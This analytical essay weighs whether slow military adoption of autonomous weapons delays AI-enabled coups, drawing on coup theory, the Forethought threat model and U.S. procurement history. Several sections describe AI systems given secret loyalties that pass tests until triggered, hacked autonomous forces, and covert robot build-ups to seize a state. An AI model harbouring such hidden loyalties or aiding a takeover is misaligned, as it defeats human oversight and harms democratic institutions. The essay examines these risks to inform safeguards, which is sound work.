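# Slow military adoption of autonomous weapons as an argument against near-term AI-enabled coups

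## Why coups have needed soldiers, and what autonomous weapons could change

Some researchers warn that a small group could seize a state once machines do the work of soldiers, because the plotters would no longer have to win many people over. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy, set out this warning at length in the institute's April 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. Skeptics reply that armed forces adopt new weapons slowly, and that people will go on operating most of them for decades, whatever AI companies achieve in the meantime.

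A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group using force or the threat of force. In a typical military coup, senior officers send units to occupy important buildings and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unchecked power, often gradually. Tom Davidson gave the example of Venezuela in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do work that would otherwise need the cooperation of many people.

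Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on a count of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. By his figures, which Lawfare quotes, 80% of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% of those in Latin America had at least one attempt in that period. Mature democracies very rarely have coups. Davidson and his co-authors say this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

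### What soldiers expect of one another

That last clause, about expectations, is close to Singh's own theory. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game in which each officer most wants to end up on the same side as the rest of the army, because choosing the wrong side is very dangerous and few officers want to fire on their own comrades. Older views treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

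Singh models this with the standard "battle of the sexes" game, in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather make the same choice than different ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a loyal commander assigns a value of 2 to backing the government with the rest of the army, 1 to backing the plotters with the rest of the army, and 0 to being on the opposite side from everyone else. If he thinks the others will back the plotters with probability *p*, joining the coup has an expected value of *p* and holding out has an expected value of 2(1 − *p*), so he joins once *p* passes two thirds. A commander who privately favours the plotters reverses the first two values and joins once *p* passes one third. An army in which most officers dislike a coup may therefore go along with it if each believes the others will, and an army full of discontented officers may stay in barracks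 if each expects the others to stay loyal.

Much of what plotters do makes sense as an attempt to raise *p*. They capture broadcasters early. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable", and that plotters do this by seizing the main stations and shutting down the ones they do not use. Davidson described another tactic from Singh's book to Filan: plotters call the top commanders together, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. The theory also helps to explain why coups are seldom bloody, since officers who think they have lost do not want to sacrifice their men.

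Expectations probably don't fully explain whether coups succeed. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who assessed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points out that the Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster and CNN Turk and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, the conspirators controlled the message for a time, until mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Rabinowitz reads that case as loyalty beating coordination, and it is hard to read the case otherwise. Support from the high command isn't enough by itself either. In Singh's account of the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, all the high-level officers supported it and it still collapsed. On either explanation, plotters need some units to act for them and the others to stand aside.

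Many rulers deliberately make that task harder by keeping presidential guards or militarized police outside the army's chain of command. Scholars call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin (2018) tested it in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using sixteen case studies and data on security forces in many countries. She found that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, more by giving some soldiers a reason to resist than by stopping the different forces from coordinating. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her later book, De Bruin (2021) adds that rival forces breed resentment in the regular army, which can provoke new attempts, and that they make an attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. Her book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, so it offers only indirect guidance on self-coups or on rich democracies.

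Some South Korean soldiers refused orders or stalled when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission. The head of the army's special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, later said he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out of the Assembly because he judged it clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). Soldiers at the election commission played for time, some by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024). A colonel refused three times to clear the troops' helicopters through Seoul's airspace, and they reached the Assembly more than an hour after the declaration, according to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. Lawmakers voted to end martial law within two and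 a half hours. The soldiers' reluctance was not the only reason they could do so, since lawmakers and citizens had also barricaded the entrances. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and both sides appealed, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

### The claim that skeptics answer

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this dependence on other people constrains even dictators. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove it, in established democracies as well as elsewhere. Such AI would be far more capable than anything available when they wrote in 2025. It would surpass the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems, and it would control robots that could fully replace human soldiers. They noted that many researchers and industry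 leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years, and that others disagreed.

They name three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI system is built to obey one person or a small group above law and institutions. A developer can build in this obedience, whereas commanders have to earn and keep a soldier's allegiance. The second is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the system's apparent principal, as a spy does. The third is exclusive access, where a handful of people have AI that can help them seize power and nobody else has anything comparable. This could happen if rising costs or a government takeover leave only one or two leading AI projects, or if executives inside a project restrict its best models to themselves. Both kinds of loyalty matter only if governments or armies use the AI, but exclusive access is dangerous even if they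 don't.

The factors also reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive whose AI systems do the research and are openly loyal to him could order them to build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems, and no human employee would be there to notice.

The Forethought researchers use these factors to derive four ways of using military AI to take over a state. The most straightforward is a flawed command structure, in which the army's machines obey a single person and that person orders a coup. Nobody needs to have planned the coup when the army buys the machines. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and has a legitimate reason to want them to obey him. Designers may also hesitate to build a weapon that refuses orders based on its own interpretation of the law, since military AI in 2025 followed instructions and left legality to its operators. The researchers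 imagine robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. Davidson told Filan that it might be entirely legal under current American law to program such robots to follow the commander in chief.

In a coup through secret loyalties, autonomous weapons would pass their tests and operate normally until someone outside the chain of command ordered them to act. That person would most likely be a senior figure at the company whose AI had helped design them. Vetting the weapons at purchase might be too late, because one generation of AI could have passed the loyalty on to the next long before any military was involved. In 2025 this was still a distant prospect. Researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to detect.

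An attacker with much better cyber tools than anyone else could hack the army's autonomous systems, disabling some and taking control of others, even if there were no fault in the systems' loyalties. The researchers concede that hacking enough systems at once sounds far-fetched, but argue that if AI from a single project had designed most of them in a hurry, those systems might share the same few flaws.

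In the last route, the plotters rapidly and secretly build their own force. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a long time, so governments have been able to notice and stop it. With AI doing the research and robots doing the manufacturing, the plotters could work faster, with almost nobody else knowing. The researchers imagine a company with a vast robot workforce, whose chief executive responds to an antitrust case by having the robots build swarms of tiny drones to neutralize military and government leaders.

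A flawed command structure, secret loyalties and hacking all require the state to have already deployed military AI widely, though not necessarily throughout its forces. If armed forces adopt autonomy slowly, that would delay these three routes but not the secret build-up, which does not require prior deployment by the state.

Davidson and his colleagues expect militaries to be cautious about automation and to vet carefully what they buy, though they think competition between states will erode that caution. They also hold that a few battalions can be enough for a coup, and that AI could help plotters even where no army has automated anything. They disagree with the skeptics largely about how many years caution will delay automation and whether it will last through a crisis.

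Replacing soldiers with machines would not necessarily favour plotters, either. Machines would lack the concern for comrades and the fear of a later trial that may have slowed the troops in Seoul, but a false radio announcement would not bring them over to the plotters' side unless their designers had made them responsive to such things. Developers could also build machines that refuse to take part in a coup. The Forethought researchers recommend this, along with dividing control of military AI among several officials. Dividing control resembles the counterbalancing that De Bruin studied, but rival forces protect a ruler chiefly because some soldiers find reasons to resist, and a machine would resist only if someone had arranged for it to do so beforehand.

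### From remotely operated to autonomous weapons

How close any army has come to such machines depends on what counts as autonomous, and people apply the word to very different weapons. The usual reference is a U.S. Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review within 90 days. It classifies weapons mostly by who selects the target. The examples below come from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

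| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Steers the vehicle or weapon from a distance | Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, until the final dive |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets; the weapon may track them and steer itself to them | The quadcopters with which Ukraine struck Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 |
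| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an engagement that the weapon has begun | The Altius 600 and 700 drones from the American company Anduril, as marketed |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, and need do nothing more | The Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars |

The table's categories overlap. "Remotely operated" describes how a person steers a vehicle, and a remotely operated aircraft can carry weapons from a more autonomous category. The Switchblade itself could pursue a chosen target after losing its data link. This ability is called terminal guidance, and the directive classes it as semi-autonomous when an operator has selected the target. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones because they can select and engage targets without waiting for anyone's approval.

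The most important distinction is between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and it depends on how narrowly the operator has to choose the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator may choose an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An order to attack any tank of a certain model would not qualify as choosing a specific target group. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against one formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it then hunted for the separate tanks.

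A weapon's level of autonomy can also depend on its users' orders. Anduril markets the Altius as a drone that a person supervises, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack, so armed forces have reportedly used it as a semi-autonomous weapon. An army that owns such drones could raise their level by changing its rules, without buying new drones, which matters for any argument that relies on slow procurement.

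Even weapons in the most autonomous category fall some way short of what the Forethought researchers describe. The Harpy has arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon for more than thirty years, but it would be of little use for holding a parliament building or arresting a minister. The definition concerns how targets are selected, not whether a machine can do the rest of a soldier's job or whose orders it obeys.

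Decision-support software helps people find targets, plan or choose, but does not itself apply force, so it does not belong on the ladder. The U.S. Department of Defense likewise leaves systems that are not weapons outside the directive. Armies can adopt this software much faster than autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires in the war in Iran. An army that relies on such software still needs people to carry out orders, and their ability to refuse is the check that plotters would most like to remove. But the software also creates a new weak point. In one Forethought scenario, a few officers hack the army's AI adviser and have it tell all personnel, at the same moment, that the coup already has the military behind it.

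## The argument from slow adoption, premise by premise

The skeptics' reply to the Forethought researchers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To seize a state, a small group needs armed force that will obey it without the consent of many other people.
2. Only weapons that work without human operators provide such force.
3. The state must field these weapons in quantity before anyone can turn them against it.
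4. Armed forces take decades to field a new kind of weapon in quantity.
5. Therefore, no coup of this kind is near.

The argument rarely appears in full. Davidson, who disagrees with it, has discussed more of its steps than its supporters have, mainly because interviewers have asked him about them. Specialists in military technology defend something close to premise 4, but they are discussing war rather than coups.

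### Force that obeys without consent

Premise 1 rests on the fact that even dictators are constrained by their dependence on other people. But a leader who already holds office can get quite far without open force. Davidson, interviewed by Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, gave the example of Hungary, where Viktor Orbán put pressure on the media and altered the electoral system. Even so, Davidson found it hard to see how anyone could gain complete control of the United States quickly in this way, since changing the Constitution takes supermajorities in Congress and among the states, and senators face re-election only every six years. He suggested that such a leader might then turn to the military. Premise 1 therefore seems sound as a claim about seizing complete power quickly.

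Premise 2 is too strong, because plotters have often taken power with human soldiers. Autonomy would reduce the number of people who have to agree to a coup. Drones still normally have pilots, so plotters who want to use them need pilots who will go along. Jake Steckler writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) that all the uncrewed systems in the war in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot, and many need a crew.

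Davidson thinks obedient machines would also help plotters after they had taken the capital. Mass protests can constrain a new regime because human armies are very reluctant to fire on their own civilians, but machines that simply followed instructions would fire. He concedes that automating the army would not by itself keep a country running if people refused to work for a government they considered illegitimate. He told Filan about a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. To outlast such resistance, plotters would need machines that could do a large part of the country's civilian work. Skeptics could make more of this point than they do, since it means that AI would have to be well established in the economy as well as in the army. Wiblin answered that people might keep working if they thought resistance was hopeless.

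### Whose weapons, and how many

Premise 3 contains two claims, that the force must be large and that it must belong to the state. Davidson disputes both.

He told Filan that a coup could succeed with only 10% of an army's AI systems secretly loyal to the plotters, provided that the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A designer worried about coups might well choose inaction as the safe response when it is unclear who is in charge, but systems that did nothing would not resist a small force carrying out a coup.

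His objection to the second claim is harder for skeptics to answer, because it treats slow adoption as a danger. Davidson described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which a company, or a network of companies using the same AI, openly expands into materials, construction, electronics and robotics, and everyone welcomes the growth. Meanwhile the armed forces adopt new technology slowly, perhaps because they are worried about coups. Eventually the company has enough industrial capacity to switch to making weapons within a few months, and threatening to do so might be enough. The assumption that only the state will have an automated force therefore becomes less safe the more slowly the state automates.

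Davidson also has doubts about his own scenarios that are unrelated to the speed of adoption. He expects a real automated military to use hundreds of different AI systems, which would control hundreds of kinds of equipment and interact in complicated ways, rather than identical robot soldiers running one program. He told Filan that it might be very hard for an AI company to make all of these systems secretly controllable, especially with military contractors reviewing the designs and the armed forces already looking for Chinese interference. Filan added that an executive who had given an AI a hidden loyalty ought to worry that it had hidden aims of its own, and should hesitate to put it in charge of weapons. Davidson accepted part of this. A company planning a coup would probably want its AI in the army before its rivals' AI, since a coup would be much less certain to succeed if a competitor's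 systems ran half the force. But fear of its own AI would discourage the company from rushing, and presumably so would a military that was slow to buy.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who accepts all the premises can still draw too strong a conclusion. "No AI-enabled coup will ever happen", "no coup through an automated army will happen soon" and "we have more time to build safeguards" are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

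Slow adoption can't show that AI will never enable a coup, because it only delays an automated army, and an automated army is only one way AI could help plotters. Davidson thinks such a coup probably won't happen, but his reason is political. He thinks power is widely distributed today, and that the people who hold it can see the risk in advance and have an interest in preventing a coup. He declined to give 80,000 Hours a probability, but said he wasn't confident that the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States was below 1%. Wiblin put the chance "a fair bit higher".

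If the premises are true, they do support the claim that no coup through an automated army will happen soon. Wiblin came close to this position in a question. He pointed out that Congress has a large say in military procurement and military law, and would not want either the generals or the president to seize power. It might therefore hold back military AI until it was convinced that a power grab was improbable. Procurement specialists describe bureaucratic delay, which slows adoption even if nobody is thinking about coups. The delay Wiblin described would happen only if enough legislators noticed the danger and won the argument. Davidson agreed that people would raise the alarm and take precautions, but he was less sure that they would prevail, since they might have no evidence of secret loyalties while the other side could point to foreign adversaries building up their forces.

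The claim about time is the easiest to defend, because it requires only that armies adopt autonomous weapons later than they otherwise would and that someone uses the extra time. That time would be most useful against a flawed command structure, because legislators and designers could decide whom the weapons should obey before the army had bought many of them.

The benefit of slow adoption is less clear against secret loyalties, because they could already be in place before any army automates. But a long wait is dangerous for the plotters too. Davidson told Filan that five years after a company had trained a model to be secretly loyal, someone might discover a better test, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the scheme.

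Investigators who suspected such a loyalty would have two main options, which Davidson discussed with 80,000 Hours. They could train a new model from scratch while watching everything that went into it, which would be very expensive and mean doing without the help of the best existing AI. Or they could use an equally capable AI from an independent developer, if there was one, to audit the suspect AI. Slow adoption would therefore probably improve safety more in a world with several leading AI projects than in a world with one.

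### Who expects armies to be slow

Paul Scharre provides the clearest support for the word "decades" in premise 4. He is a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, and he is now a vice president at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, also for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that a shift to swarming was "probably eventually likely to occur over the next several decades". He uses "swarming" to mean large numbers of drones cooperating and adapting to the enemy on their own. Tens of thousands of drones were then in use at the front in Ukraine, but people steered most of them remotely, and the drones hardly worked together.

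Scharre thinks adoption is slow because armed forces are often very conservative about such changes, partly because nobody really knows what will work until there is a war. He also sees a strong belief among senior American officers that people should stay "in the loop", although this is not official policy. However, since at least the 1980s, warships and air-defence batteries have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. Scharre expects this narrow area of machine control to grow until, several decades from now, swarms of thousands of drones fight along an entire front, with people directing them only loosely. He therefore expects something like the automated force that Davidson fears, and disagrees mainly about when it will arrive.

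The summary published with the interview adds that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the U.S. defence budget, a figure Scharre uses to dispute talk of an arms race with China. The figure is weak evidence of slow adoption, because spending is a poor measure of it. According to Steckler, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone. At that price, an army could add a good deal of autonomy before the spending became noticeable in a budget the size of the Pentagon's.

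History also offers some support for the premise. In *AI on the Frontline*, Sarah Kreps (2025) points to early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the U.S. Navy's first attempts at networked battle management. Both were technically viable well before they were widely used. Long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine kept them in limited trials or niche roles for years. However, Kreps describes this lag as a feature of earlier technologies and contrasts AI with them, so her examples are evidence of how militaries have behaved in the past rather than a forecast.

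Skeptics can also appeal to a more general argument that AI will bring change slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and institutions adapt slowly. But they explicitly exclude military AI, so anyone who relies on them still needs a separate argument that armies will adapt slowly too.

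### Why having a technology is different from adopting it

Much of that separate argument comes from what Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls adoption-capacity theory. As Steckler summarizes it, how fast an armed force adopts a technology depends on its money and on the internal changes it must make to use the technology at scale. An army can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

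The main obstacle to adopting drones depends on the type of drone. The U.S. Air Force plans to fly a small number of uncrewed jets alongside its crewed fighters. Steckler regards this as largely an extension of what the Air Force already does, so cost is likely to matter more than reorganization. Small expendable quadcopters are cheap, but using them in huge numbers would require new logistics, training and tactics, which a government can't get simply by spending more. U.S. defence appropriations reached a record of about $1 trillion in 2026, but Steckler warns that without cultural and bureaucratic change, extra money could push the Pentagon into buying immature technology or more of the costly systems it already has.

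Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, uses the term "innovation fallacy" for the mistake of judging a state's prospects by what it invents. In his view, a state gains a transformative military advantage only if it can also spread the invention through its forces. Scharre similarly told Rodriguez that in earlier revolutions in tactics, getting the tank or the aeroplane first mattered less than working out what to do with it. If they are right, we can infer fairly little from rapid progress inside AI companies about what armies will be able to do a few years later.

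Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, adds that automation works best where institutions have already settled what the task is, what counts as success and which data to trust. A warehouse meets these conditions much better than a battlefield does. A coup would meet them worse than almost anything, because it is a dispute over who has the authority to give orders. Automated forces might therefore be unreliable tools for plotters, but they might also be unreliable defenders of the government, which would help the plotters.

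All three theories are limited as answers to Davidson because they explain why an army may need a long time before it can fight and win wars in a new way against a capable enemy. A coup requires far less, because the plotters only have to hold a few places and persuade everyone else to stay out of it. An army that Horowitz or Ding would consider a slow adopter could still own enough autonomous weapons to be dangerous at home.

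### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler builds on Horowitz and Ding and gives the most detailed account of what slows adoption in the U.S. military. He is a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI governance, and a former Army aviation officer. He interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. His case study is the autonomous drone, which he defines as one that can navigate, make decisions on board and carry out complex operations without human control.

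Steckler introduces the subject with the Army's fitness test. In 2013 the Army began developing a replacement for its old test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It tried a new version in 2017, made it official in 2022, ran into continuing problems and criticism from Congress, and established another version in June 2025. Steckler reasons that if changing a fitness test takes twelve years, changing how the military fights will be harder. The comparison is a little unfair because no enemy was forcing the Army to hurry, but the same is normally true of an army in peacetime.

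He sorts the obstacles into eight kinds, which often overlap:

| Barrier | What it covers | One of Steckler's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Research and engineering still needed to make the systems work | The best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | Resistance from individuals and teams | In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre warned that more drones would take resources from crewed aircraft |
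| Bureaucratic processes | Procedures for buying anything or changing anything | An official history of attempts to reform defence purchasing from 1960 to 2009 has the subtitle *An Elusive Goal* |
| Political obstacles | Resistance from legislators, companies, campaigners and voters | Thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon AI project in 2018, and Google did not renew the contract |
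| Industrial challenges | Factories, workers, components and investment | Chinese drones make up 90% of the American commercial market |
| Testing and evaluation | Proof that a system is safe and works in realistic conditions | Testing takes 21% of the development cost of fixed-wing aircraft |
| Integration complexities | Training, doctrine and trust within units | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis in Yemen postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat |
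| Oversight constraints | Human decisions that remain once a system is in service | American pilots reported waits of up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

A drone that clears one of these barriers still faces the others. Even after engineers make a system work and the military buys it, the military must still train units and persuade officers to use it. This limits how much AI itself could speed up adoption. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the world might go within a couple of years from AI that is no help with military research to hundreds of millions of AI systems working at the level of human experts. That much research labour could do a great deal about the technical barrier, and perhaps something about manufacturing and testing, but it would do less to change officers' habits or the politics of a defence budget.

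The barriers are higher for some systems than for others. Steckler thinks the computers and sensors needed for capable autonomy on large, expensive aircraft are probably within reach already, while small, cheap drones still need significant breakthroughs. He suggests the result may be many cheap drones with human operators and far fewer large autonomous ones. If so, the most numerous machines in the American armed forces would still need human operators, who could refuse an order. Software-only military AI is easier to build and spread, though he expects it to face many of the same institutional obstacles.

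Steckler's study is strong evidence that adoption will be slow in peacetime, but it doesn't establish premise 4 in the form skeptics need. He gives no date for an autonomous force. He says the change in mindset that wide adoption would require "could take years", which suggests a shorter delay than decades. He also expects a total war with an equal adversary to reduce most of the barriers. His study is about battlefields, where an enemy jams signals, sets up decoys and shoots back. Plotters who took a capital by surprise might face much less of this, although their machines would have to deal with crowds and buildings instead of tanks.

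The eight barriers also protect against a coup in different ways. A shortage of batteries or motors delays everyone, including a private company building its own force. The company would avoid the Pentagon's paperwork but would still need the components, and Steckler says that even wartime urgency could not easily overcome American dependence on China for batteries, rare earths and simpler chips. Testing, political opposition and oversight are more valuable because they give particular people a chance to examine a system and object to it.

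But a determined leader can lower those barriers. Steckler describes oversight constraints as highly flexible and dependent on the decisions of individual leaders. Davidson described to Filan how a president might exploit this while the government was rushing AI into the military during a period of tension with China. In his scenario, critics warn that machines loyal to the president would let him stage a coup, but he has already made examples of people who opposed him, and he gets his way. The person setting the pace of adoption would then be the one who stands to gain from it, and the armed forces' past record would be a poor guide to how long adoption would take.

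## How long armed forces take to buy and absorb new weapons

The most expensive American weapons take more than a decade to reach the first troops who can use them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Forty-three of the largest had taken an average of eleven years to reach "initial operational capability", which usually means that some units have a basic version of the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Another 17 had not reached that point and were expected to take more than twelve years.

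These averages are probably too low, because they leave out programmes with no current delivery date, and a cancelled programme never reaches the milestone. The Space Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before cancelling it in April 2026. Even so, eleven or twelve years is not "decades", and skeptics who defend that word have to add the time an armed force needs after the first deliveries, which GAO's averages do not include.

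### From a stated need to a first delivery

A programme begins with a requirement, a formal statement of what the armed forces need. Until 2025 the Pentagon produced these through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which was notoriously slow. Officials settle what a weapon must do years before anyone has built one, and engineers then work to that fixed description even as the threat and the technology change. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026), an article for the U.S. Army War College, puts the usual time from concept to deployment at five to ten years and partly blames these rigid requirements. GAO's averages are higher, presumably because GAO looks only at the most expensive programmes.

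Next, the Pentagon has to secure funding years ahead, before it understands whether a project makes sense, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), written for a House subcommittee in June. Officials then have a reason to spend the money quickly, before it goes to another programme, and a weak project can survive for a long time. The Army has tried three times since 2018 to give soldiers augmented-reality headsets. It produced nearly 10,000 that didn't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

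Congress can also slow adoption. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler about asking a House subcommittee for funds. He needed room to experiment, but the members wanted a line-by-line account, and he left feeling that he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". The Air Force has wanted for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one that copes better with jamming, but the appropriations committees have repeatedly stopped it. Even urgent purchases have to wait for funding. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced counter-drone contracts worth billions of dollars but had committed only $50 million, less than 1% of the total, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026). The rest depended on Congress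 providing the money in the new fiscal year.

The Biden administration launched the Replicator initiative in August 2023 to get around delays like these, promising several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Three months later, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the funding was still uncertain. By the deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

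Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, had decided to use money already in the services' budgets because she thought this would be quicker than asking for a separate fund. But the services controlled that money, and they made the Replicator team use the services' existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers on it may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office then managed the Switchblade as an aircraft while another managed it as a munition. The shortage of American factories and components also limited output.

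Replicator is good evidence that a high-level sponsor and a deadline aren't enough to field weapons quickly in peacetime. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. The operator of the Switchblade, one of the program's drones, normally picks the target, so thousands more of them would not have created a force that could work without its operators.

A new system can take years to enter service even after an early first flight. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter for surveillance and targeting, began with an urgent request from commanders in 2011. The Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. It then needed six more years of development and assessment before the Navy could use it in operations, in 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

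The missile-defence system THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) took longer still. The Pentagon signed the contract in 1992, began tests in 1995 and fielded the first system in 2008. After years of failed tests, the manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. Rushing therefore caused some of the sixteen-year delay, so pressure from the top might not shorten every programme.

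### From delivery to routine use

The Pentagon's checklist for changing how it fights covers doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy. Buying a weapon provides only the materiel. The Replicator drone program came with no new doctrine (official guidance on how to fight) or organization, so units received drones without being told how to use them.

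The Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones had a promising start. In Iraq in 2006, a unit called Task Force ODIN combined several kinds of drone with Apache attack helicopters and kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said the combination raised mission success rates from 80% to as much as 95%.

In 2014 the Army began a more permanent version, putting Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command. It chose the Shadow because the aircraft was familiar and could work with the Apache, and it saw the pairing mainly as a stopgap after retiring its old scout helicopters. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle. Working with the drone also gave already busy Apache crews more to do. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, told Steckler that infantry units had valued the same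 drone for reconnaissance, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

Some units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat zones, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons involved, says the Army named it the top aviation battalion of 2021 partly because it had persisted with the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, the Army was still publishing papers praising the idea.

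Steckler blames a culture that resists new methods but sticks to whatever it has chosen, because officers win promotion by reporting success. The case is also the best support here for the claim that adoption takes decades. Nineteen years after Task Force ODIN, the Army had still not made this kind of teamwork routine, although it had owned both aircraft the whole time.

Soldiers who distrust a weapon can leave it unused, which slows adoption in the sense that matters for war. This kind of delay is less reassuring about coups, because the unit already has the weapon. The Shadow drone needed trained operators, so nobody could have done much with it without them. A fully autonomous weapon that a unit had received and ignored might be available to anyone with the authority or the passwords to activate it.

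Training causes much of the delay for complicated equipment. Army operators of the larger drones need at least a year of training before they fly real missions, and longer before they can take charge of an aircraft. Courses for small drones are much shorter. The Army started a three-week course in 2025, and the Marine Corps has courses of two to fifteen days. These may be too short, since Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

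Ukraine's experience with the F-16 gives an idea of how long armed forces take to absorb an existing weapon, even in a war for survival. Other air forces had flown the jet for decades. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16s, and experienced Ukrainian pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months, and had crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently.

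Autonomy should eventually reduce the amount of training that operators need, so training will probably delay adoption less as the machines improve. Maintenance may be a more lasting obstacle. The catapults that launch medium and large drones in Ukraine break after about twenty launches. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, a company that builds uncrewed ships, asked Steckler what would happen if a seagull flew into the engine intake of a ship with no crew to clean it out. The armed forces also lack a supply system that could store, track and move enough batteries.

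All this work gives technicians and supply officers a chance to refuse to support a coup. Their refusal would matter most in a long struggle, and much less if the plotters needed only a few hundred charged drones for one night.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried to shorten several of these delays. In 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered JCIDS abolished. The Pentagon also replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each responsible for a whole group of related weapons. In principle, this prevents splits like the one that left two offices managing the Switchblade.

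Congress put parts of two reform bills, the SPEED Act and the FoRGED Act, into the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The law requires the defence secretary to ensure that the purchasing system supplies the armed forces quickly, gives priority to the people who will use the equipment, and tests ideas through experiments with those users. The law also encourages competition and buying commercial products.

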